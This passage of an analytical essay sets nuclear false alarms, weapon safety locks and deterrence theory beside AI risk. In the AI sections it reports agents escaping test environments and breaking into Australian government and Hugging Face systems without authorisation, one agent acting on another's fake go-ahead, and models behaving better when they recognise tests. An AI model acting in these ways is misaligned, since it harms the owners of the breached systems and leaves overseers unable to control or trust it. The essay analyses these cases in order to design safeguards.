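The third row adds common-cause failure. If 5% of the first sensor's false alarms come from something that also triggers the second, such as a fault in a computer that handles both signals, then the two agree on about 510 false alarms instead of 10, and their agreement is much weaker evidence of a real attack. The last row describes roughly what happened in 1979, when one source showed an attack and the others showed nothing.

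The daily chance of attack is the weak point of the calculation, because nobody can measure it, and it also changes over time. If leaders in a crisis put it at 1 in 1,000, the same single alarm implies about a 50% chance of attack, even though the sensor is no more accurate. A false alarm is much more dangerous in a crisis than in a quiet week, because leaders have more reason to believe it and feel they have the least time to check it.

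### AI in warning and decision support

Lin writes that nobody seriously proposes letting a computer decide on a nuclear launch. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* gives some reasons to think this will last. An opponent could try to fool such a system with false data, there are no nuclear wars to train it on, and American law already restricts fully autonomous nuclear decisions. These are good reasons, but they only concern the launch decision. An article in War on the Rocks argues that keeping AI from taking over the weapons does little to prevent unintended launches. The 1979 tape, for example, gave people false information but didn't launch anything.

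It is unclear how far nuclear command systems already use AI. Shanahan, a retired general who was the first head of the Pentagon's AI centre, wrote in September 2025 that he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to build AI directly into these systems. But participants at a Washington roundtable in February 2026 assumed that some components already contained AI, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). Shanahan and the participants may mean different things by AI, and governments publish very little about its use in these systems.

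Lin uses the 1979 alarm to explain how AI could add errors. A realistic training tape contains all the data that sensors would send in a real attack. An AI model combining that data would almost certainly have reported an attack, because nothing in the data looked wrong. Finding the error required checking other sources. The example somewhat understates what AI could do, since a model connected directly to the radar stations would have received the same reassuring signals as the officers. But its designers would have had to ensure that the connection bypassed the computer with the tape in it.

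People may also believe the machine too readily, which psychologists call automation bias. Lin imagines a fully automated chain that starts with the satellites and ends with a confident recommendation to the leader. The country can say that a human is in control because the leader makes the final decision, but the leader knows only what the system has reported. A person who accepts every alarm doesn't count as a second sensor in the table, so the chance of attack stays at 1% however many such people approve the alarm. Shanahan expects the bias to be worst in a crisis, when time is short and the evidence is ambiguous. Kahn (2022), in *Mending the “Broken Arrow”*, worries that people like Petrov will no longer be in a position to intervene.

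Shanahan is more concerned about AI outside the nuclear system. Large language models, the kind behind ChatGPT, could shape an intelligence assessment that is later used in nuclear planning, and the people relying on it might not know that AI was involved. He wants analysts to disclose any such use.

Something similar happened in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an American intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), which recounts the CNN story by Lillis and Cohen, adds that an analyst had used a chatbot to combine public information with secret intercepts about the cargo, and then used AI to write the report.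 Aircraft were in the air and troops were preparing to board when a closer review found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

One of CNN's sources said the report "almost started a war", as Ruberry (2026) also notes in *Experts warn of AI warfare risk*. That is one anonymous person's opinion, and boarding a ship does not have to lead to war. The incident ended in a familiar way, with somebody checking the evidence again while there was still time. A missile warning might not have left enough time to do that.

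### Where AI could lower the risk

Lin does not conclude that AI should stay out of nuclear forces altogether. He lists six things that make a use less risky:

- Mistakes would do little harm.
- Companies already use AI for something similar.
- People have time to review the result.
- There is a clear right answer to compare it with.
- The rest of the system can carry on without the AI.
- Some independent mechanism can limit the damage if it fails.

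Lin does not combine these into a score, because they measure different things, but the more of them a use satisfies, the more sense it makes. Predicting when a missile part will wear out satisfies most of them. Lin also thinks AI could strengthen human control, for example by recognising authorised staff from the way they walk, or by flagging signs that someone with access to nuclear weapons has become unreliable, so that a person can investigate.

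Early warning does badly on the same list. The stakes are extremely high, officers may have only minutes to review the output, and no one has ever recorded a real nuclear attack to compare it with. Early warning could still pass on the fifth point if the AI were an extra source of advice and officers could see the original signals. Lin acknowledges that AI might also help them resolve conflicting signals faster.

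AI that checks alarms faster is worth having only if the rules for launching don't speed up with it. If software compares the sensors two minutes sooner, the president could have two more minutes to think, but commanders could also bring the decision forward by two minutes, and the extra time would be lost. One panellist at the Washington roundtable argued that slowness can calm a crisis, because diplomats and other human channels need time to work. The participants contrasted this with the Pentagon's "AI-First" strategy, which treats adoption as a race.

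### An AI accident that looks like an attack

The second danger is that an AI agent breaks into a system in another country and that country's government mistakes the intrusion for a deliberate attack. This could happen even if AI were kept entirely away from nuclear weapons. In September 2026, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai proposed ways to deal with this danger in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. A Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), describes their reasoning.

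Sisson warns that an autonomous system could malfunction, go beyond its instructions or fall under someone else's control. The country affected might then be unable to tell whether the action was accidental or ordered, which is the problem of attribution. Jiang adds that speed could lead to escalation if one side's defensive AI responds automatically to suspicious activity, and the other side mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before anybody has worked out what happened. If the target is a nuclear command network, a government might have minutes to decide how to respond.

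Their red lines partly overlap. Sisson wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would bar AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons and from attacking nuclear command systems autonomously. He would also protect energy, finance and healthcare. He wants the two countries to agree on what "meaningful human control" means, since they could otherwise use the phrase for quite different amounts of machine autonomy. He also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents. Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

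Lin concludes that nobody could verify a ban on military AI capabilities, because a government could disguise its code. The red lines restrict conduct rather than capabilities, which is somewhat easier to verify because the victim of a cyberattack can see that it happened, though not whether a person ordered it.

AI agents have already broken into a foreign government's systems without anyone ordering it. OpenAI admits in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models entered Australian government websites without authorisation in June 2026, during internal training and evaluation. TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* reports that the agent had been researching public spending on medicines when it broke into a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance system. Smalley and Greig (2026) write in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching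 Australian government websites without authorization* that the agents did not reach anyone's medical records, but that the government didn't hear about the breach until almost three months later. OpenAI had sent its warning to a public inbox, according to AFP's *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach ‘obviously unacceptable’*.

Australia is an American ally, and its prime minister called the breach "obviously unacceptable". The news broke while China's president, Xi Jinping, was visiting Washington. A commentary in The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026) asks what could happen if such an incident involved the United States and China.

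### An escaped agent in a rival's network

Suppose an American company is testing an agent on a harmless task. The agent escapes its test environment, as OpenAI's agents did before they attacked Hugging Face, and breaks into a Chinese military network because something there looks useful for the task. Chinese analysts see a skilful intrusion from American computers and have to judge whether it was an attack or an accident.

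This differs from the four nuclear alarms because the intrusion is real. In 1979, other sensors could show that there was no attack, but here they would only confirm that somebody has broken in. The mistake is about who intended the intrusion, and waiting half an hour will not correct it.

An example with invented numbers shows how hard such a mistake is to correct. Suppose the analysts think that governments are behind 95 out of 100 intrusions like this one and runaway agents are behind the other five. Washington's denial is almost no evidence, because a guilty government would deny involvement too. The company then hands over its records of the test. If records this convincing are 20 times more likely after a real accident than after an attack with forged evidence, the odds that a government was behind it fall from 95:5 to 95:100, a probability of just under a half. That is a big drop,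 but it doesn't clear the government, and the analysts have to get the records first. In the Australian case, even a friendly government waited for months. The American government might not know about the test either, in which case its first honest answer would be that it didn't know what had happened.

The situation is easier in another way, because a break-in at a supply depot does not threaten to destroy China's missiles within 30 minutes, and its leaders can take as long as they like to investigate. They lose that time if the agent gets into an early-warning or nuclear command network, because an attacker might blind those systems just before a first strike. They also lose it if automated defences hit back before anyone has looked at the evidence. Sisson and Jiang are therefore right to concentrate on nuclear command systems and on keeping people in charge of cyberattacks.

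Sisson's rule would not have stopped this agent, though, since no government sent it. Jiang's comes closer because it forbids autonomous attacks on nuclear command systems regardless of who ordered them. It would help only if each government also made its private developers contain their test agents and report escapes quickly. But if a rule excuses accidents, a government could deliberately probe its rival's network and blame an escaped agent. To discourage this, each state could accept responsibility for damage done by agents from its territory, whatever anyone intended. The victim would then have less reason to establish intent before deciding how to respond.

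## Fail-safe design and control over use

Since nobody can rule out false alarms, nuclear safety also depends on the rules for passing on a launch order and on the switches and locks inside the weapon. These last barriers before an explosion must hold whatever has gone wrong earlier, but still let a valid order through.

### Why "always" and "never" conflict

Adding a second switch to a firing circuit helps with one half of the always/never requirement but hurts the other. Suppose a single switch wrongly closes in one accident out of 1,000 and wrongly stays open in one valid launch out of 1,000. If a second switch in series fails independently of the first, it cuts the chance that an accident causes a detonation to one in a million, but doubles the chance that a valid order fails, to about one in 500. Wiring the switches in parallel, so that either can pass the signal, has the opposite effect.

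Military commanders cared a great deal about the "always" half. In the late 1950s, engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, wanted an extra safety switch on missile warheads. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* recounts that the Army objected because the switch would make the warheads less reliable. The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) describes a 1959 letter from General Thomas Power, head of the Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bombers. He wanted "a point of balance" between safety on one side and reliability and quick reaction on the other.

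The earliest weapons largely avoided the risk of an accidental nuclear explosion. Crews kept the nuclear material in a separate capsule and inserted it shortly before use, often in flight. Without the capsule, a crash could set off the bomb's ordinary explosives but not a nuclear explosion. From the late 1950s, designers sealed the nuclear material inside the weapon. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) gives several reasons for the change: capsules exposed workers to radiation, were hard to keep track of, and could not be inserted into a missile after launch. The new weapons were ready for immediate use, so they relied on switches, rather than a separate capsule, to prevent an accidental nuclear explosion.

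### Orders, keys and codes

From the late 1950s, the Strategic Air Command could send bombers towards the Soviet Union on a warning without committing the country to war. Crews flew to a set point and turned back unless they received a coded order to go on, so a bomber with a broken radio would return home. This is fail-safe design in its original sense. It works because turning back is harmless and needs no message, but it can't be used for ballistic missiles, which can't turn back. Another drawback is that jamming could stop a valid order from reaching the crew.

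The Soviet Union, by contrast, built a system in which silence from commanders could lead to a launch. Perimeter, which Western writers often call the Dead Hand, went into service in 1985 to guarantee retaliation even if an American strike killed the leadership. By most accounts, a senior leader had to switch it on during a crisis. If its sensors then detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and its links to the General Staff had failed, the authority to launch passed to a few officers in a deep bunker. They could fire rockets that broadcast the launch order to the surviving missiles.

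An American bomber turned back if it lost the signal, but a lost signal brought Perimeter closer to launch. Perimeter is therefore a fail-deadly design, though the last step before launch depended on people. Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on it, defended it as a brake on hasty decisions. A leader with an uncertain warning could switch it on and wait, confident that retaliation would follow if the attack was real. This is a serious argument because a warning leaves so little time to decide. But one event could meet more than one of the conditions for launch. If one of the Soviet Union's own warheads had exploded by accident near Moscow during a crisis, it could have triggered the sensors and cut the communication links at the same time.

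Some measures protect against the people who handle the weapons. Under the two-person rule, nobody can carry out a critical step alone. Wellerstein (2018), in *Two-man rule*, gives the example of the Titan II missile, which would launch only if two officers turned their keys at the same time, in switches too far apart for one person to reach both. The rule protects against a single disturbed or disloyal officer, but not against two who agree to act together or who both believe a false order.

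A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that keeps a weapon from arming until someone enters a code released by higher authority. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) records President John F. Kennedy's decision that June to buy such locks for all the American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands. The National Security Archive says that officials feared that an ally might seize a weapon or that someone might make "a psychotic attempt" to fire one. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, arming a weapon takes two codes, entered at or near the same time, which builds the two-person rule into the lock. Later types shut down after a few wrong guesses.

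A permissive action link (PAL), the coded lock on a nuclear weapon, mainly delays unauthorised use. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) defines use control as measures that permit authorised use and "prevent or delay" unauthorised use. A thief with a good workshop and months to work might defeat the lock, so the government also needs guards and troops who can recover a stolen weapon.

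The lock also depends on how carefully people treat the code. O'Donnell repeats a claim by Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, that the Strategic Air Command set the launch codes of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros to avoid delays in entering them. The Air Force later denied ever using that code, and *The secret code is 00000000* (Bellovin, 2004) objects that Blair confuses PALs with other systems for controlling use. If Blair is right about the zeros, the missiles effectively had no lock, and the people responsible chose this because they cared more about "always" than "never". The Navy made a similar choice openly. *Nuclear Warhead Safety* (Drell, Foster and Townes, 1990) reports that, as of 1990, missile submarine crews received the order to launch from outside but needed no outside code to carry it out.

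### Goldsboro, 1961

Codes control who can use a weapon, but in a crash nobody is giving orders, and the weapon has to stay safe on its own. In the 1950s designers relied on two kinds of device for this. A ready/safe switch, which the crew worked from the cockpit, blocked the firing signal. Environmental sensing devices measured acceleration or air pressure and closed a circuit only under conditions like those of a real delivery, so a bomb in a storeroom could not arm.

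On 24 January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs of nearly four megatons each fell out. Wellerstein (2013), in *The final switch*, quotes a Sandia review and an internal Sandia film that show how far one of them got:

1. As the aircraft twisted apart, it pulled out a pin that normally kept the bomb's generator off.
2. The bomb fell from the bay, which pulled a cable free and started the generator.
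3. Pressure switches registered the fall, the parachute opened and a timer ran.
4. The batteries came on, and when the bomb hit the ground a crush switch sent the signal to fire.
5. The ready/safe switch was still on "safe", so the signal went no further.

The other bomb fell without a parachute, and its timer never started the high-voltage battery. According to the National Security Archive, the impact turned its ready/safe switch to "armed" but also broke the switch's contacts. The 1987 review that Wellerstein quotes says the bomb's conventional explosives went off when it landed, while Wolfgang says that neither bomb's explosives did.

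The last switch on the bomb with the parachute was a poor safeguard, even though it held and one could say the bomb worked as designed. A small motor turned the switch whenever it received 28 volts, the standard supply on the aircraft, so a loose wire in a crash could have armed the bomb. The Sandia film mentions about 30 incidents in which such switches had moved by accident. We can't calculate a failure rate without knowing how many switches were in service and for how long, but with that many incidents, nobody could have claimed that the chance of failure was one in a million.

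The case is instructive because the other devices had not broken down. A bomb that falls out of a disintegrating aircraft goes through the same pressure changes as one dropped on a target, so the sensing devices closed correctly. The break-up was a common cause that defeated several safeguards at once. One safeguard even contributed to the failure, because the pin came out by the cord that crews used to pull it from the cockpit. Power had complained about these cords in 1959 for operational reasons, and the Air Force was already removing them, a change that both safety and readiness required.

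### Strong links, weak links and one-point safety

In 1968 Sandia set up a group to study how weapons behave in accidents. *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998) explains that until then, analysts had calculated the chance of a detonation with elaborate models that assumed accident damage would make one less likely. For example, solder would melt in a fire and break the circuit, or a short circuit would disable the weapon. When the engineers burned and crushed real parts, some of these assumptions proved badly wrong. Charred circuit boards conducted electricity in places nobody had predicted. The group collected the burned boards in a room and showed them to visiting officials.

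Real accidents also combined hazards that designers had considered one at a time. In 1964 a bomber slid off an icy runway in Indiana and caught fire, exposing its weapons to severe cold and then intense heat. Since nobody could list every combination, the engineers looked for a design that would stay safe even in those they had not foreseen. They called it Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety, and it has three main parts.

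The first is isolation. A metal barrier surrounds the parts that can set off the explosives and keeps stray electricity out. The barrier needs an opening, because a perfect one would prevent deliberate detonation as well as accidental detonation.

That opening is closed by a strong link, a rugged mechanical switch that moves only when it receives a particular pattern of pulses, often 24 of them. If each pulse can take one of two forms, 24 pulses allow about 17 million patterns. A wrong pulse locks the switch. The weapon does not store the pattern, so an accident can't release the pattern from inside it. The usual design has two strong links of different types. One opens the path when the crew enters the right input, and the other opens it when the weapon has flown as expected.

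No strong-link switch survives every fire, so the design also needs a weak link. This is a part the weapon can't work without, such as a capacitor, made of material that melts at a fairly low temperature. In a fuel fire, the capacitor fails permanently while the strong links still hold, so the weapon can't fire even if they fail later. Wolfgang compares this to a melting race between an ice cream bar and a steel lock. The outcome depends on where the heat is. In the first generation, the capacitor was not always near the switch, and Plummer and Greenwood admit that a local hot spot could have defeated a strong link before the capacitor melted.

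One-point safety covers a different hazard, which is that a bullet or a fire could set off a weapon's explosives. A nuclear weapon works by setting off explosives all around its core at almost the same instant, whereas a bullet or a fire is likely to set them off at a single point. If that happens, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT must be less than one in a million. The shape and materials of the core itself must ensure this, without help from any switch. For decades designers checked it with two-dimensional computer models. Drell and colleagues report that when faster computers made three-dimensional calculations possible in the late 1980s, these showed that the risk for some warheads was greater than anyone had believed.

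### Why the fixes took decades

Sandia had the new design by 1972, and the first weapons with it entered service in 1977. At the start of 1990, twenty-nine years after Goldsboro, only 52% of American weapons had it. Drell and colleagues, who reviewed warhead safety for Congress that year, give the example of a missile that bombers carried while on alert at their bases. People had warned since 1974 that a fire on the runway could scatter the missile's plutonium or even cause a nuclear explosion. The government took the missile off the alert bombers in June 1990, after the concerns became public.

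Cost was one reason for the delay, because almost every weapon needed changes. The services waited to replace old weapons with new ones rather than refit them. The good safety record was another reason. When a review in the mid-1970s was unable to establish how unsafe the existing weapons were, senior officials pointed out that none had ever gone off by accident and ordered more studies, according to the National Security Archive. In 1979 the Pentagon accepted the case for urgent work on four types of weapon, but they were still a concern years later.

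Officials also weighed safety against military performance. Weapon makers can use an explosive that needs an impact of about 1,200 miles an hour to detonate, compared with about 100 for conventional explosive, but it has only two-thirds of the energy per pound. Using it in the Trident II submarine missile would have meant weaker warheads, about 10% less range, or seven warheads instead of eight. In 1983 officials kept the conventional explosive because they judged that a missile on a submarine was well away from the public. The decision was defensible, but the panel thought it should be reconsidered because the warheads sat beside a rocket motor that could detonate.

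OpenAI similarly ran its internal tests without the safeguards it used on public products. Inventing a safeguard does little good until someone accepts the drawbacks of using it everywhere it is needed.

### The numerical limits and what tests can prove

American officials once considered limits that now look alarmingly loose. One early Pentagon study reasoned that the public would tolerate nuclear accidents about as often as major natural disasters. Weaver reports that it proposed a ceiling of one accidental explosion in 125 years for atomic bombs and one in 100,000 years for hydrogen bombs. In March 1968 Carl Walske, the Pentagon official responsible for atomic weapons, set much stricter limits, which still apply in essence:

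- In normal storage and handling, the chance that a weapon detonates because of a malfunction must not exceed one in a billion over its lifetime.
- In an accident, such as a crash or a fire, it must not exceed one in a million each time.

Both limits apply before the weapon receives the signal that begins arming, and both concern only faulty components. They don't cover a false warning or an officer's decision to launch, so a weapon that meets both limits can still be used in an accidental war.

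Testing alone can't show that a weapon meets a safety requirement as strict as one in a million. If a device fails with probability *p* on each trial, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is roughly e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. Setting that equal to 5% gives *pn* ≈ 3, so after *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. To support a claim of one in a million, engineers would need about three million trials that resemble real accidents, all without a failure. The United States had 32 nuclear weapon accidents between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. By the same rule, that record is compatible with a chance of up to about 9% per accident. The bound should be higher still, because many of the early bombs had no nuclear capsule inside and so couldn't have produced a nuclear explosion.

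Engineers get around this by testing parts. Showing that a strong link fails less than once in 1,000 times takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, and if two such links fail independently, their combined failure rate is below one in a million. Independence is the weak point, as with any redundancy, because testing each link separately can't establish it. Weaver is nonetheless confident that a properly built weapon meets the limits in any accident. Drell and colleagues say it is physically impossible to confirm the numbers for every contingency, and that it is more useful to find and remove the largest risks.

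The second view is the more convincing reading of the numbers, but the weapons are probably much safer than the tests alone can prove, because the case for their safety also rests on physics. An engineer who knows the melting points of a capacitor and the steel around it can predict which will fail first without running three million fire tests.

### Counterparts for AI

Each of these measures has a rough equivalent in AI. The table pairs them and gives the condition that made the nuclear version work.

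| Nuclear measure | AI counterpart | Condition for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers turn back without a go order | An agent stops when its permission runs out or it loses contact | Stopping is harmless |
| Two-person rule | Two employees must approve any copying of a model's weights | Nobody can reach the weights another way |
| PAL | Chips that run a model only with a valid code | The lock stays attached to the thing it protects |
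| Environmental sensing devices | Software that allows an action only in the setting it was meant for | Accidents don't look like normal use |
| Strong links | Human approval before consequential acts, through a channel the agent can't use | Nothing else can produce the signal |
| Weak links | Passwords and access keys that stop working when monitoring fails | The keys fail before the barriers do |
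| One-point safety | A model that never learned the dangerous skill | The system is harmless even when a safeguard fails |

Strong links suggest the most useful lesson for human approval, which is that an approval should take a form agents can't produce, such as a code from a device that only the supervisor holds. During the OpenAI tests, an agent that had held back from an unauthorised action took it after another agent posted a go-ahead. The approval was ordinary text, which every agent could write. That is like arming a bomb with 28 volts on an aircraft full of 28-volt wires. For the same reason, a program that treats a supervisor's silence as consent after ten minutes is fail-deadly, while one that cancels the action is fail-safe.

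Microsoft has drafted rules of this kind for its own models. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) reports that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. The draft requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and a revision is meant to guide development from 2027.

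In nuclear terms, the draft puts "never" ahead of "always". This is much easier for a company than for a nuclear command, because an agent that leaves a spreadsheet unfinished doesn't weaken a country's deterrent. The choice gets harder when a customer will switch to a rival whose agent finishes more tasks, or when the customer is an army. The draft also describes how a model should behave, which is closer to an instruction in a crew's manual than to a lock. Training may make a model follow it nearly all the time, but nuclear designers still put strong links in the weapon even though they also gave crews strict instructions.

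### Where the conditions fail

The obvious safe state for a bomb is to do nothing, and stopping is equally harmless for a chatbot. But an agent may be halfway through moving a hospital's records when its permission runs out, and stopping then could leave the records unusable. It may also have started other programs that keep running without it. Developers can often create a safe state by having the agent work in small, reversible steps and requiring approval just before any irreversible one. Some jobs, such as balancing a power grid, need a person or a simpler system ready to take over. The fail-safe principle therefore applies to agents too, but someone has to work out the safe state for each job.

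Human approval also works only if requests are rare enough for people to take them seriously. Launch crews train for an order that may never come, whereas a supervisor whose agents ask for permission 200 times a day will soon start approving requests without reading them. Requiring approval only for the few acts that are high-stakes and irreversible makes it much more likely that somebody reads the request.

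The analogy with PALs fails once anyone besides the developer has a copy of the weights. A PAL works because it sits inside a weapon that is hard to open and that nobody can duplicate. Anyone who downloads or steals a model's weights can run them on other machines, with software that requires no code, and can retrain the model to remove its refusals. The developer's codes then have no effect, and publishing the weights makes this loss of control permanent. While the developer holds every copy, the two-person rule fits well, because a single dishonest employee is a threat in both cases. Locks on chips, like PALs, stay attached to the objects they protect, but they help only if nearly all the chips able to run the model have them.

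Testing is where the analogy fits worst. AI is much easier to test in volume, because a developer can run a model three million times and nobody could stage three million bomber crashes. But the 3/*n* rule assumes that the trials resemble real use, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models increasingly distinguish tests from real deployment. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it, whereas a capacitor melts at the same temperature in a test as in an accident. If the model recognises every test, three million clean runs provide no evidence about how it behaves elsewhere. If it fails to recognise 1% of them, only 30,000 runs count, and the upper bound on its failure rate is one in 10,000 rather than one in a million.

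A one-in-a-million limit is very strict when applied to 32 accidents in three decades, but a model that takes ten million actions a day would fail ten times a day at that rate. Developers also replace their models every few months and have to establish a new safety record for each one, whereas a warhead design may stay in service for thirty years.

AI mostly lacks an equivalent of the physics that lets weapon engineers rely on a few thousand tests. Nobody can yet look inside a model and show that one part will fail before another. But engineers can use ordinary methods to examine safeguards outside the model, such as an access key or an isolated network, which is a good reason to place the most important barriers there.

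### Should there be a number?

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, want nuclear states to agree on a maximum risk of accidental launch, for instance one in ten million a year, whatever mix of AI and older technology they use. They argue that a promise to keep a human in the loop doesn't show how large the risk is. They base their proposal on how nuclear power stations are regulated. In 1986 the American regulator said that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation. Regulators can increasingly set a target like this and let engineers choose how to meet it.

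The method is an event tree, which follows a fault through each safeguard that might stop it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI system reports a false threat once a year. Other systems fail to correct it one time in 100, operators miss it one time in 100, and leaders then act on it one time in 1,000. Multiplying these gives a risk of one in ten million a year, which is exactly the ceiling. If the operators see only the AI's summary instead of the original data, and miss half of the errors that reach them, the risk rises to 50 times the ceiling, even though the number of humans in the loop hasn't changed.

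The example shows that the exercise is useful for comparing designs, but the total is much less trustworthy. By the 3/*n* rule, eighty-one years without an accidental launch show only that the yearly risk is probably below about 4%, and no one can measure how often a frightened leader will believe a false report. Saltini and Pan accept that states may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, but they think trying would still be worthwhile because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees.

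Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that the AI debate is weakening existing safety limits. In established safety engineering, society first decides how much risk it will accept, and engineers must then show that a particular system stays below that level in a particular use. For nuclear power, the engineer Chauncey Starr suggested an upper bound of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the ordinary risks of daily life. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies have kept terms such as "safety case" but dropped the numbers and the specific use. The companies promise, for example, that a model won't cause a large-scale catastrophe, without saying what probability of one would be unacceptable. In Khlaaf and West's account, talk of a race with China then serves to justify putting such models into military systems that would fail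 the older standards.

Khlaaf and West's complaint about missing numbers is fair, as is their point that a general test score can't certify a model for choosing targets. Two of their other claims are weaker. They treat fears that models will act on their own against safeguards as speculative, but agents did so in the later Hugging Face attack. They also say the nuclear era's limits came from broad democratic deliberation. That may be true of nuclear power, but Walske set the limits for weapons in a letter to the Atomic Energy Commission, and the Pentagon had earlier guessed what the public would accept.

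The weapon limits were still of some use, even though Drell's panel could not prove in December 1990 that any warhead met them. The panel could say that nearly half the stockpile lacked the equipment to meet them, and could object that taking those weapons off alert was not enough while they stayed in the war reserve. Without a written limit, officials could have kept answering that nothing had exploded yet. AI developers could get the same benefit from a limit they can't fully verify, if it specifies the use and the harm, and someone outside the company can check whether the required safeguards are in place.

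## Second-strike capability and stable deterrence

Locks and switches keep a nuclear weapon from going off without an order, but they can't stop a leader who orders an attack because waiting seems more dangerous. How dangerous waiting seems depends largely on which weapons each side would have left after an attack.

### Wohlstetter's argument

In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Albert Wohlstetter (1958), a strategist at the American research institute RAND, argued that a country deters an attack only with the weapons that would still work afterwards. A second-strike capability is the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate with unacceptable damage. Wohlstetter was disagreeing with most Western commentators of the late 1950s, who thought that nuclear weapons had made all-out war nearly impossible because each superpower could destroy the other.

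The journalist Richard Rovere had written that ten American hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that the Soviets would aim at the bombers first. Even if each stood at a separate site in an extremely strong shelter, the chance of one surviving would be about one in a million. And survival is only one of six hurdles that a retaliatory force has to clear:

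1. It must operate for years in peacetime at a bearable cost and without serious accidents.
2. It must survive the attack.
3. Its leaders must decide to retaliate and get the order through.
4. It must reach enemy territory.
5. It must get past the enemy's air and missile defences.
6. It must destroy its targets even if the enemy has built shelters.

Weapons that do well at one hurdle often do badly at another. Missile submarines are easy to hide but hard to send orders to. The missiles the United States was about to station in Europe could reach the Soviet Union quickly, but the Soviets could destroy them with little warning. Wohlstetter feared that missiles able to strike first but not to retaliate would look like preparation for a surprise attack, and so provoke a war. The Soviet missile force grew more slowly than many Americans expected, but the argument about weapons surviving an attack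 doesn't depend on that forecast.

### The fear of a surprise attack

Wohlstetter compared two vulnerable arsenals to a gun duel in a Western, where shooting first is the only reasonable hope of surviving. In the same year, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* whether small chances of attack could grow because each side fears that the other will attack out of fear. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) gives the example of a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar simply leave, but either may still shoot because he believes the other is about to shoot in self-defence.

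This fear can lead to an attack when a country's leaders expect to lose more by waiting than by striking first. Suppose the country loses nothing if peace holds and 100 if its rival strikes first. If it strikes first itself, it loses 40 when the rival's forces are vulnerable, because little retaliation follows, and 90 when they can survive. Let *q* be the probability its leaders assign to the rival attacking if they wait. The expected loss from waiting is then 100*q*, so striking first is the better choice once *q* exceeds 40% against vulnerable forces, but only once it exceeds 90% against forces that can survive.

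*The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960) calls this threshold the critical risk. It also depends on how bad peace is. If the country is losing a smaller war, so that even peace means a loss of 20, the expected loss from waiting becomes 20 + 80*q*. The threshold against vulnerable forces then drops from 40% to 25%, while the threshold against forces that can survive drops only from 90% to 87.5%. Survivable forces therefore help most when leaders are desperate. Strategists use the term crisis stability for a situation in which neither side gains by striking first, even if it fears an attack.

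The two cases differ only in the rival's forces, so a country is safer when its rival's weapons are safe from attack. Schelling accepted this conclusion. The US Navy had to search for ways to detect submarines, in case the Soviets found one first, but Schelling thought Americans should also hope no such method existed.

Larger arsenals can help for the same reason. Suppose a country needs 100 missiles left for retaliation, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one. If the country starts with 200 missiles, the attacker needs slightly more than 200. If it starts with 400, the attacker needs more than 800, and if it starts with 800, more than 2,400. Disarmament may therefore make a surprise attack easier, although a larger arsenal also has more weapons that could be involved in accidents.

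In Schelling's model, fear between calculating opponents surprisingly adds nothing to the danger until it passes a threshold, and then it makes war certain. With the 40% threshold, suppose both sides know that each has a 20% chance of attacking through madness or error. Neither has a reason to strike, and both know this, so the danger stays at 20%. If one side's chance rises to 41%, its rival should strike. Both know that too, so war becomes certain.

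Fear builds up gradually if countries respond to it by becoming quicker to fire. A frightened government can tell its warning officers to accept weaker evidence of an attack. The officers will then miss fewer real attacks but act on more false alarms, so the rival has a reason to accept weaker evidence too.

### Waiting out a false alarm

Schelling (1960) pointed out in *Meteors, Mischief, and War* that an accident can't start a war unless somebody decides to attack because of it. Leaders are most likely to make that decision when they think an hour's delay could be disastrous.

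In the earlier crisis example, one alarm from a good sensor meant about a 50% chance of attack. That is above the 40% threshold and far below the 90% one, so the alarm could justify striking a vulnerable rival but not one whose forces can survive. The comparison is rough because, if enemy missiles are already in the air, some of the silos a first strike would hit are empty, and striking saves less than the example assumes.

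If enough of a country's forces would survive an attack, its leaders can wait to find out whether an alarm is real before retaliating. Their rival knows this, so it has less reason to fear a hasty attack and can wait too.

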